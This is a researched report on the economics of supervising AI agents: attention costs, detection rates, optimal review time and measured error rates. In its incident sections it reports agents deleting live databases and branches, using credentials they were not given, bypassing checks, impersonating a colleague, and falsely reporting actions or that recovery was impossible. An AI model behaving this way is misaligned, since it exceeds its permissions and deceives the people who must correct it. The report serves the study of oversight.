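# How much human supervision AI agents are worth: the economics of attention, error and autonomy at work

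## What is traded when a person supervises an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Whoever hands over the task still answers for the result and has to decide how closely to supervise the work. This means weighing the hours that close supervision takes, which the person could spend on something else, against the actions that loose supervision lets through and the person would have stopped.

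Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case that shows the tradeoff between preventing errors and saving the user's attention. A user asked Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's files, and programmers keep some branches on their own machines (local branches) and share others through a server (remote branches). The agent listed the remote branches and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Asking the user would have settled this, but an agent that asks before every command, as Claude Code does by default, would also have asked about all the harmless commands that came before.

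Here, a misjudgement is an action or result that the responsible person would have stopped or changed had they seen and understood it, whatever its cause. Anthropic separates overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes, where it wrongly believes a shared resource is its own. Both are misjudgements, because the effect on a colleague whose branch was deleted is the same. A deletion can still be a misjudgement if the user approved it without understanding which branches it covered.

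Supervision is the human effort of preventing, catching or repairing misjudgements. Its attention cost is the value of what the person would otherwise have done with that time and concentration.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

Some of this effort comes before the agent starts work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. To reduce later review and repair, the developers wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and drafted plans with it. They could not always tell in advance how much guidance a task needed, or when giving it became more trouble than the agent was worth.

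Once work begins, a person can approve actions beforehand, watch them as they happen, or review them afterwards.

A person usually gives approval through an approval prompt, a pause in which the agent asks them to allow or refuse a proposed action. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, with separate penalties for notifying the person, for the time the person takes to answer, and for every period in which the task stays unfinished. The paper considers questions about missing information, but the same penalties apply to approval prompts. One penalty can be large while another is small. An agent with other work to do loses little by waiting, but the interruption may considerably disrupt a person who is concentrating on something else, even if the answer takes one keystroke.

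It is hard to say how much time an interruption takes from a person's work. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks. After an email alert, people took on average nine and a half minutes to get back to any of the programs they had left. Those who had responded to the alert at once then needed another sixteen and a half minutes to resume where they had been. These times varied widely, with standard deviations larger than the averages. A similar figure, 23 minutes, is often quoted as the time lost to an interruption. Gloria Mark, whose research it comes from, told Gallup that it is the average time until people resume interrupted work on the same day, and that they typically fit in about two other tasks first, so much of that time is spent on other work and is not lost. In an experiment by Mark,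 Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, people finished interrupted tasks sooner, with no difference in quality, but reported more stress, frustration and effort.

All of this evidence predates AI agents, and an alert that opens an inbox is more likely to draw people into other tasks than a yes-or-no prompt is. On average, an approval takes up far less than 23 minutes of a person's time, but probably more than the second needed to press a key.

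Watching an agent in real time avoids the interruption but occupies the person for the whole run. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did it, and mostly skimmed when they did. One developer who spotted a mistake midway found that redirecting the agent did not get it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) had eight people try existing agents and heard much the same complaint. One participant would rather have done the task alone than check every step.

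A person who reviews an agent's work afterwards can choose when to do it, but has to read the work and sometimes redo it. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that code they had not written took longer to understand, and that they had to reread everything after each correction because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues timed the stages in a study where 48 people supervised simulated agents through short tasks such as filling a shopping cart. An average run lasted about four minutes, of which 13% went to confirming results, 9% to locating the error and 78% to the agent's own execution, including the steps it had to redo. A mistake found at the end therefore takes a long time to fix mostly because of the work the agent has since built on it.

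### Misses, false alarms and the cheapest total

A check can fail by letting a misjudgement through (a miss) or by stopping a harmless action (a false alarm). Its detection rate is the share of misjudgements it catches. These terms apply both to a person reading a prompt and to a software filter. Anthropic measures the fraction of dangerous actions that its own filter lets through (the false-negative rate) and the fraction of benign actions that it blocks (the false-positive rate), and notes that in practice lowering one rate tends to raise the other.

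When misjudgements are rare, even a good check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them misjudgements, and a check catches 90% of the misjudgements but also stops 5% of the other actions. It catches 9 misjudgements, misses 1, and stops about 50 harmless actions, which is five or six false alarms for every real one. Each alarm takes attention, and a long run of false ones encourages people to approve actions without looking (approval fatigue), so they eventually miss real misjudgements too.

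It is better to let an agent make some misjudgements, because the attention needed to prevent them is worth more than the damage they do. Economists who study accidents long ago gave up the aim of preventing every accident. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi took it as axiomatic that accident law exists mainly to reduce "the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding accidents". Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, disputes a good deal of Calabresi's book but keeps this as a useful starting point, adding that the sum should include the cost of running the system.

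Software engineers reason this way about outages. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from Google's book on running reliable services, gives the example of a service with $1 million in revenue that could raise the share of requests it handles correctly from 99.9% to 99.99%. If every request is worth the same, the improvement brings in $1,000,000 × 0.0009 = $900, so it isn't worth making if it costs more than that. According to the chapter, one further increment of reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the one before.

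The argument holds only if the sum includes losses that fall on other people. A supervisor who counts only their own losses will check too little. For example, a remote branch may well belong to someone other than the user who wanted it removed.

### Chance, size and reversibility

An error count alone is a poor guide to where attention should go. Google gives the example of a contact-management application in which one fault occasionally stops profile pictures from loading and another shows a user's private contacts to someone else. Both faults might produce the same number of errors, but only the second would justify taking the whole service down for repairs. Anyone supervising an agent therefore has to estimate the chance of a misjudgement separately from the size of the loss it would cause. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, which is the average damage per task if nobody checks.

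Reversibility is how fully, quickly and cheaply a person can undo an action's effects. Anthropic treats the branch deletion as irreversible, which is prudent because the work is lost if nobody has a copy, although a colleague who does have one can upload it again in a minute. By contrast, Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without any check beforehand, because version control software records each change and makes the edits easy to review later.

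Actions are harder to undo once they affect systems outside the agent's own workspace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", asked a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent to an earlier point would have ended the waiting, but the account would still have been renamed and the message sent. Payments are worse because an agent restored to an earlier state may issue the same payment again.

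Reversibility also affects which kind of supervision is worth having. Reviewing a code edit the next morning can recover nearly all of the loss from a mistake, but reviewing an email is worth far more before the agent sends it, because very little can be recovered afterward. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an agent that asks only after taking an irreversible action as offering notification rather than control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, so the choice among approval checkpoints, monitoring and batch review should depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

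### Two older ideas: scarce attention and the decision to ask

The idea that attention is scarce comes from the economist Herbert Simon. In a 1971 essay, excerpted at length in Conversable Economist (2015), he argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient, and Simon suggested that friends include their reading time when working out what a newspaper costs them. He also proposed a test that fits AI agents rather well. A new unit in an organisation relieves everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more information than it puts out. An agent whose questions and reports take longer to deal with than the original task fails this test, however good its work. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies similar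 reasoning to fleets of agents, where no single supervisor can review every decision and the problem becomes how to allocate attention.

Simon did not say when a machine should interrupt. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), did. The paper describes LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then go ahead and fill in an appointment, ask the user, or do nothing. Horvitz's rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, that is, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, then

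expected utility of acting = *p* × (value of acting when wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting when unwanted),

and the other two options have formulas of the same form.

Invented numbers for the branch case show how the rule works. Suppose deleting the remote branches is worth $5 if the user wants it and costs $500 if not, doing nothing is worth zero, and a question costs $1 of attention and always gets a correct answer. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the branches deleted, acting is worth 5*p* − 500(1 − *p*) and asking is worth 5*p* − 1. Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 20%, and acting without asking is better still only when *p* is above 99.8%. An agent that is 90% sure should therefore ask, because asking has an expected value of $3.50, compared with −$45.50 for going ahead.

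The two thresholds change with the circumstances. If the question costs $3 because the user is concentrating on something else, asking is worthwhile only between 60% and 99.4%. If the action is easy to undo, so that an unwanted deletion costs $10 instead of $500, the agent can act without asking at 90%. Horvitz's framework covers a single decision, but a long task contains many, each depending on the earlier ones.

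### Four tasks for a worked example

The following chapters return to one example, in which an agent does four kinds of task for a person whose attention costs $1 a minute, or $60 an hour. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Task | Chance of a misjudgement | Loss if nobody catches it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal note | 5% | $20 | $1 |
| Code edit on a branch | 5% | $200 | $10 |
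| Email to a customer | 2% | $2,000 | $40 |
| Change to a live database | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 |

The database change accounts for about 95% of the total expected loss of $1,051, even though it is the task on which the agent is most reliable. The agent gets the note and the code edit wrong equally often, but the cost of an error differs tenfold between them. Even a perfect check of the note would prevent only $1 of loss on average, so it isn't worth more than a minute of anyone's time.

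The table leaves out reversibility, which also matters. The person can correct the note or revert the code edit later with little effort. The email can't be taken back once the customer has read it. Whether the database change can be undone depends on how recent the last backup is and what other systems have since done with the wrong data.

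## How much checking is worth its cost?

A check is worth making if the loss it prevents is larger than what it costs. The prevented loss is the chance of a misjudgement (*p*) multiplied by the check's detection rate (*d*) and by the avoidable loss (*L*), meaning the damage the misjudgement would do minus the cost of fixing it once someone catches it. The costs are the reviewer's time, any false alarms and the delay. A person should therefore check when

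*p* × *d* × *L* > cost of reviewer's time + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F* + cost of delay,

where *f* is the share of harmless actions that the check stops and *F* is the cost of each of those false alarms.

In the worked example, an email to a customer has a 2% chance of containing a misjudgement, which would lose $2,000. Suppose a five-minute review catches 60% of the bad emails but also holds back 5% of the good ones. Each good email held back costs $60 in rewriting and a late answer, and waiting for the reviewer costs $2 per email. The review prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $24 of expected loss per email. It costs $5 in the reviewer's time, $2.94 in false alarms and $2 in waiting, or $9.94 in total, so it is worth doing.

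People often leave out the detection rate. Kovrr's *Oversight ROI Depends on a Rate Nobody Measures* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells risk-assessment software, points out that the usual test compares the cost of review with *p* × *L*, which assumes the reviewer catches every error. In the email case, this would put the benefit at $40, but reading the emails is a net loss if the reviewer catches fewer than about one bad email in four.

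Another reason to count false alarms is that a reviewer could catch every bad email by rejecting all of them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) therefore holds the false-alarm rate fixed in its model of detection. How suspicious a reviewer should be before stopping something depends on the cost of a false alarm relative to the cost of a miss, a rule that Qian (2026), in *Removable Defects*, takes from C. K. Chow's work of 1957 and 1970. If holding back a good email costs $60 and sending a bad one costs $2,000, the reviewer should hold back any email they think, after reading it, has more than a 2.9% chance (60/2,060) of being bad. That may feel overcautious, since most emails held back at that level of suspicion would be fine.

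### How long to look

The break-even rule assumes that a check has a fixed length, but a reviewer can usually decide how long to look. Suppose that a reviewer who checks for *s* minutes catches a misjudgement with probability 1 − e^(−*αs*), where *α* measures how quickly the reviewer finds misjudgements. With *α* = 0.2, the probability is 18% after one minute, 63% after five and 86% after ten. The reviewer catches the same share of the remaining misjudgements each minute, so later minutes add less.

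Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses this curve to model people checking AI drafts, and traces it to Bernard Koopman's work from the 1940s on searching for hidden targets. If a minute of attention costs *w*, and we leave false alarms and delay aside, the total expected cost is

*C*(*s*) = *pL* × e^(−*αs*) + *ws*.

The first term is the loss from misjudgements that the reviewer misses, and the second is the reviewer's time. One more minute costs *w* and reduces the expected loss at a rate of *αpL* × e^(−*αs*). The reviewer should stop when the two are equal, and solving for *s* gives

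*s*\* = ln(*αpL*/*w*) / *α*.

If *αpL* is at most *w*, even the first moment of checking costs at least as much as it saves, so the best amount of checking is zero. The results for the four tasks, with *α* = 0.2 and *w* = $1, are as follows.

| Task | Expected loss unchecked | Best checking time | Misjudgements caught | Expected loss left | Time plus loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal note | $1 | 0 min | 0% | $1 | $1.00 |
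| Code edit on a branch | $10 | 3.5 min | 50% | $5 | $8.47 |
| Email to a customer | $40 | 10.4 min | 87.5% | $5 | $15.40 |
| Change to a live database | $1,000 | 26.5 min | 99.5% | $5 | $31.49 |

About 40 minutes of checking reduces the total expected loss from $1,051 to $16. Nearly all of the benefit comes from checking the database change. Checking the code edit gains only $1.53, so it isn't worth doing if the reviewer loses even two minutes to the interruption. Giving every code edit a ten-minute review would be worse still, because each review would cost $10 of time and prevent $8.65 of loss.

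Every checked task is left with the same $5 of expected loss, whether it started with $10 or $1,000, because checking removes a fixed share of the remaining loss per minute. When $5 remains, checking removes it at a rate of 0.2 × $5 = $1 a minute, which is exactly what the minute costs. In general the remaining loss is *w*/*α*, which doesn't depend on *p* or *L*. The error rate the reviewer should accept still varies by task. The chance that a misjudgement gets through is 2.5% for the code edit and 0.005% for the database change.

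Checking time also grows slowly as the stakes rise. The database change has 25 times the expected loss of the email but should get only about two and a half times as much checking. Multiplying the expected loss by ten always adds ln(10)/0.2 = 11.5 minutes of checking, whether the loss goes from $100 to $1,000 or from $1 million to $10 million. Qian reaches a similar result in a different way: the share of errors a detector misses has to fall in inverse proportion to the loss, but the cost of achieving this grows only with the logarithm of the loss.

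A change in the value of the reviewer's time changes the best checking time by the same amount for every checked task. If a minute costs $2 instead of $1, that time falls by 3.5 minutes, and the code edit is no longer worth checking. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022) similarly proves that in physical searches with this detection curve, a searcher should spread extra effort evenly over the area already searched. Dividing a fixed number of minutes among tasks is a somewhat different problem, which a later chapter covers.

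Lijo concludes that a more accurate agent saves checking time but does not reduce the number of errors that get through, at least until it is reliable enough that checking stops altogether. If the agent gets 1% of customer emails wrong instead of 2%, the reviewer should cut the check from 10.4 to 6.9 minutes, and the share of bad emails reaching customers stays at 0.25%. Making the work easier to check saves time and also reduces the number of errors that get through. If clearer sources or a list of changes doubled *α* while the agent still got 2% of emails wrong, the reviewer would also spend 6.9 minutes on the email, but the remaining expected loss would fall from $5 to $2.50.

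### Whether to delegate at all

So far the agent has always done the task, but the person could do it instead. The last column of the table shows roughly when they should. Delegating the email costs $15.40 in checking and remaining risk, plus the time spent giving instructions and making occasional repairs. Someone who could write it flawlessly in ten minutes should therefore do so. For the database change, the equivalent figure is a little over half an hour. People also make mistakes, so delegation is worthwhile for somewhat shorter tasks than these figures suggest.

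In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) study a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. They find that the best choice switches abruptly. If an email takes 14 minutes to write, delegating it costs $15.40 for a reviewer with *α* = 0.2, who should write all such emails personally. For a slightly faster reviewer with *α* = 0.25, delegating costs $13.21, so that reviewer should delegate every one. Two equally sensible people in the same job can therefore use agents very differently. Huang and colleagues also let the worker's interests differ from the employer's, which a later chapter covers.

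For longer tasks the agent's work is often simply not good enough, and the cost of redoing it can outweigh everything else. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, worked this out for OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, such as writing reports and building spreadsheets, drawn from 44 occupations. An expert lets the model try, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the result is unsatisfactory. If *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the time the expert needs to do the task alone and *a* the share of results the expert accepts, then

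expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *a*) × *H*.

Across 220 tasks, the expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work ($361 at median wages) and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt ($86). GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, and graders preferred its work to the human expert's 39% of the time. If only those results are acceptable and the expert redoes the rest, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone. The model alone was 90 times as fast. Graders preferred the older GPT-4o's work only 12.5% of the time, so the expert would have finished sooner without it. The expected cost in money is calculated the same way.

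Delegating saves time when the acceptance rate, *a*, is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is 28% with these figures. The threshold depends mostly on how long review takes compared with doing the work. If an expert could review the same tasks in 20 minutes, an acceptance rate of 6% would be enough.

The model scores are now out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives that model a GDPval score of 84.9%, against 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These scores include ties, whereas the 2025 formula counts only wins. The public leaderboard reports both measures, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. If the expert accepts ties and the other times are unchanged, a score of 84.9% makes the expert about 2.3 times as fast as working unaided. OpenAI did not report a score for the later GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article. Review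 time also limits how much better models can help. Lijo points out that even if every result were acceptable, the 109 minutes of review would limit the expert to about 3.6 times their unaided speed.

Acceptance rates vary widely across other kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 did at least as well as a paid professional on 15.8% of projects in a benchmark of freelance work such as architecture, animation and web apps. If review took as large a share of the working time as in GDPval, a person would gain from using an agent on the research tasks but lose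 on the freelance projects.

A high average score does not necessarily mean that a person can use the work as it is. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own organisation. The best models met 65% of the requirements, but a manager would still have rejected or revised every result. The exception was a simple chart-making task, which they dropped because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. In a November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither newer model met the standard for an employee.

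The GDPval formula understates the speedup because it assumes that the expert redoes every rejected result from scratch. When other experts rated the GPT-5 results that had lost to a human's, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". Lijo therefore gives a range for GPT-5, from 1.12 times as fast if every failure needs a complete redo to 3.56 times as fast if failures take no time to fix.

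The formula assumes that the expert's review catches every serious mistake, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic ones. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, which is at most 2% of all its results. Using GPT-5 saved about $54 per task. If reviewers missed one catastrophic result in five, an average loss of about $15,000 per miss would cancel the saving.

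### When the assumptions fail

The optimal checking time depends on *p* and *L*, which a supervisor can only estimate. Underestimating the risk costs more than overestimating it. A supervisor who thinks the database change is ten times safer than it is will check it for 15 minutes instead of 26.5, which raises the expected total cost by $33, while one who thinks it is ten times riskier will check for 38 minutes and raise the cost by only $7. Misjudging the size of the loss has the same effect, because the formula uses only the product *pL*.

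A supervisor who is unsure of the chance of a misjudgement should use the average of the plausible values rather than the most typical one. If the chance could equally be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the average is 3.7%, and the best checking time for the database change rises to 33 minutes. Uncertainty about an agent's reliability is therefore usually a reason to check more.

Lijo tested how misplaced trust affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs against company filings. Looking up all nine lines of a brief would expose any error. In one comparison, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, the reviewer let none through. When told that the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. It corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, so the errors that got through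 were in lines it hadn't checked. Based on the time values in its instructions, the reduced checking saved about 21 minutes per draft but caused 135 minutes of later damage. People may behave differently, and the reviewer also departed from the formula by checking either everything or nothing in 96% of another set of reviews.

It takes many checks to establish that an agent is reliable enough to leave alone. By the formula, checking stops being worthwhile when *p* falls below *w*/(*αL*), which is 2.5% for the code edit, 0.25% for the email and 0.005% for the database change. Lijo applies a standard statistical rule: if *n* thorough checks find no errors, a supervisor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that an agent is below these thresholds therefore takes about 120 error-free checks for code edits, 1,200 for emails and 60,000 for database changes. A supervisor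 can realistically do that many for code edits, but will almost certainly have to keep checking database changes.

The detection curve is also too generous. It approaches 100% as checking time increases, but some errors don't show up however long a person looks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who oversaw agents ran tests and inspected results without producing the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same whether or not a task's defects were easy to find. Suppose that no amount of reading can reveal 30% of the misjudgements in a database change. The best checking time falls only slightly, from 26.5 to 24.7 minutes, but the remaining expected loss rises from $5 to $305. More checking of the same kind would be wasted. The reviewer would do better to test the change on a copy of the database, make a fresh backup, or do the work themselves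 if it takes less than about five and a half hours.

Detection curves can take other shapes. If a reviewer has to understand a whole file before noticing anything wrong, a short look is useless, so the choice is between a long check and none. Lijo found that the logarithmic relationship does not hold under other curves, but too much trust in the agent still never leads to more checking.

A risk-neutral owner treats a 1% chance of losing $100,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $1,000. Few small businesses would do the same. If the owner considers losing the database five times as bad as its dollar value, the best check is 8 minutes longer. Risk aversion therefore justifies more checking, but only modestly more until the loss becomes large enough to ruin someone. Qian shows that any fixed miss rate becomes too high as the possible loss grows, so either the detector must keep improving or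 the owner must limit the loss itself, for example with a spending cap.

Finally, the formulas treat errors as independent, but one mistake can cause many others. If an agent has misread a price list, every quote it sends that day will be wrong, and a person who catches the first one can prevent the rest. This argues for checking more carefully at the start of a batch, and less carefully later if the early results are clean. Losses from linked errors also arrive together, which matters to anyone averse to risk.

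Repeated attempts and second opinions are worth less when errors are related. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that an expert who keeps asking GPT-5 to try again would be 1.39 times as fast as one working alone, assuming a 39% chance of success each time. If GPT-5 instead always succeeded on 39% of tasks and never on the others, each retry would waste nearly two hours. They expect retries to do better than the first calculation assumes, since the expert can correct the instructions. The data company Toloka provides some evidence on second opinions in *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*. When two models from different companies failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. Two checks that each catch 80% of misjudgements would together miss 4% if they were independent but 20% if they had the same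 blind spots, in which case the second check would add expense without catching anything more.

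## How often do agents misjudge, and what does it cost?

The break-even rule requires estimates of *p*, the chance of a misjudgement, and *L*, the avoidable loss. Companies, journalists and users have described many misjudgements in detail, which gives some idea of *L*. Estimating *p* is harder because people report the tasks that went wrong and rarely count the ones that went well.

### Overeager actions and honest mistakes

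Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. Besides the deleted remote branches, the log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token (a credential that works like a password) to an internal computing cluster. Another agent tried to change the structure of a live database by running migrations on it. The company attributes all three cases to overeagerness.

Other examples from the log are less dramatic. One agent hit a login error and, without asking, searched configuration files for other credentials. Another was told "cancel my job" and tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster. When a software release failed a preliminary check, an agent tried again with the check switched off.

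Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that a developer lost data in July 2026 because Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

The two are hard to tell apart. Anthropic calls the branch deletion overeager but also says the agent misinterpreted an instruction, which sounds like an honest mistake. The distinction matters mostly for prevention. A rule against using credentials the user didn't supply could stop an overeager agent, but a rule against touching live data does nothing if the agent believes it is working on a test copy. In that case the agent needs better information, or no access to the live database.

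### What some incidents cost

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's coding agent. As Fortune (2025) reports, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. It then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data manually. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving its restore function and developing a mode in which the agent can only plan.

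The false report could have done more harm than the deletion, since the data would have stayed lost if Lemkin had believed it. Lemkin told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge such statements. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" deserves the same caution, because a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour that doesn't give the real cause. Public records of the incident disagree on whether the data loss was permanent. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes it as permanent.

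Fault for another incident is disputed. In December 2025 a service run by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down. The Financial Times reported, according to Reuters, that the outage lasted 13 hours and began when engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured access role. It says the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more frequent with AI tools.

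Both accounts could be largely true. The deletion was a misjudgement if the responsible engineer would have stopped it, even if tighter permissions should have made it impossible. The size of the loss is less clear. If no customer asked about the outage, most of the loss was probably the engineers' time. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Each review takes a second person's attention, so the reviews may eventually cost more than the outage did.

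In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the whole edited second season of a reality show. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeated the newspaper's report that hundreds of days of work were lost, but noted that AI's role was disputed. Five days later, Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) reported that the broadcaster's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the broadcaster had to recut the series and postpone it to 2027. The case therefore doesn't belong in a count of agent errors.

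*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from September 2026, drawn from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. An agent was reconciling accounts at a financial-services company when it came across a corrupted empty value. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the problem. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. Someone checking on it once an hour could easily have noticed only after the money was spent.

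Recovery often takes more than returning the agent to an earlier state. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, annotated by an AI model, and judged that returning to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the error.

### What users report

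Incidents that reach the news are unusual. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader picture, based on 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities devoted to AI. The researchers looked for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect, and excluded service outages, general complaints and lack of ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. A language model sorted the posts, and 4,367 of them described at least one failure. Some described several, so the total was 6,623 failure reports, which the researchers divided into 23 types.

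Most of the common types waste time or money rather than destroy anything. The following made up the largest shares of the reports.

| What the agent did | Share of failure reports |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed or expected course | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
| Used far more resources than the task deserved | 9.1% |
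| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |

Complaints that an agent took a consequential step without asking were more than three times as common as complaints that it asked too often (276 versus 81). The gap may partly reflect what people bother to write about, since they are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question.

Dividing 4,367 by 163,487 gives 2.7%, but that isn't the rate at which agents fail, because the denominator counts posts, many of which aren't about a particular task. Users may also post several times about one failure and never about hundreds of successes. In a validation sample, the model that sorted the posts found only about two-thirds of the failures that human readers identified. Mittal and colleagues say they used Reddit to find out what kinds of failure exist, not how common they are.

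They then surveyed 73 experienced users, mostly software engineers and researchers. Each user read descriptions of five types of failure and said whether they had experienced each one, so only 14 to 17 people judged each type. Fifteen of 17 had seen an agent defer to them against the evidence, and 5 of 17 had seen one bypass a security control. Only one of 14 had seen an agent expose private information. How often a type appeared on Reddit had essentially no correlation with how many surveyed users had experienced it.

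Memory was no better a guide, since only 36 of the 73 could recall a specific failure before reading the descriptions. Thirteen of 16 had experienced excessive flattery or apology, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Participants also thought the most severe types of failure were the hardest to notice, which suggests that user reports undercount them.

The share of people who have seen an agent fail at least once depends on how many tasks they delegate as well as how often agents fail. A person who delegates 1,000 tasks to an agent that goes wrong once in 1,000 has a 63% chance of seeing a failure. Cawley's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (2026) likewise reports a share of firms, not a failure rate per task. A firm that runs 10,000 agent tasks has a 50% chance of at least one incident if about one task in 14,000 goes wrong.

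Collections of incidents can't give an error rate, because they don't record how many tasks agents performed. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data security software, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. That could mean agents are dangerous or that people use them billions of times. Such collections also include disputed cases, such as the Kiro outage, which the AI Incident Database lists alongside Amazon's rebuttal.

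### Error rates in tests and recorded sessions

Researchers can measure how often agents fail by giving them a fixed set of tasks and recording every result. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, borrowed this method from epidemiology, where researchers follow a defined group of people and count who falls ill. They gave 106 agents, built on nine models, the same 20 data-analysis tasks in a simulated workplace. The agents gave a wrong answer or none in 631 of 2,120 attempts, or 30%.

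In a second study, 200 agents each worked through 18 tasks, and the researchers counted how often the agents went beyond the assignment. They counted actions such as opening or listing things outside the task folder, inspecting the machine, trying something the system blocked, and using private information the agent had found. Agents went beyond the assignment in 641 of the 3,600 tasks, or 18%, and 72 agents accounted for all of these cases. Many users wouldn't mind an agent listing the contents of a neighbouring folder, so the share of tasks with a misjudgement was probably well below 18%.

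*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) counted errors per decision instead of per task. It found 270 failures in 9,017 decisions, or 3%, in records from a 2025 benchmark where agents had to pursue a goal within constraints. But a task takes many decisions, and those failures came from only 950 runs, or about 28 failures per 100 runs. If each decision had an independent 3% chance of failing, a 20-decision task would contain at least one failure 46% of the time. The true share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster within a task, which also matters for deciding when to check on the agent.

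The same researchers examined recordings of coding agents working on real projects and found 52 errors in a test set of 78 sessions. The sessions were not a random sample, and the labels are provisional. Many errors of this kind do little harm. In one session, for example, the agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, and the attempt failed.

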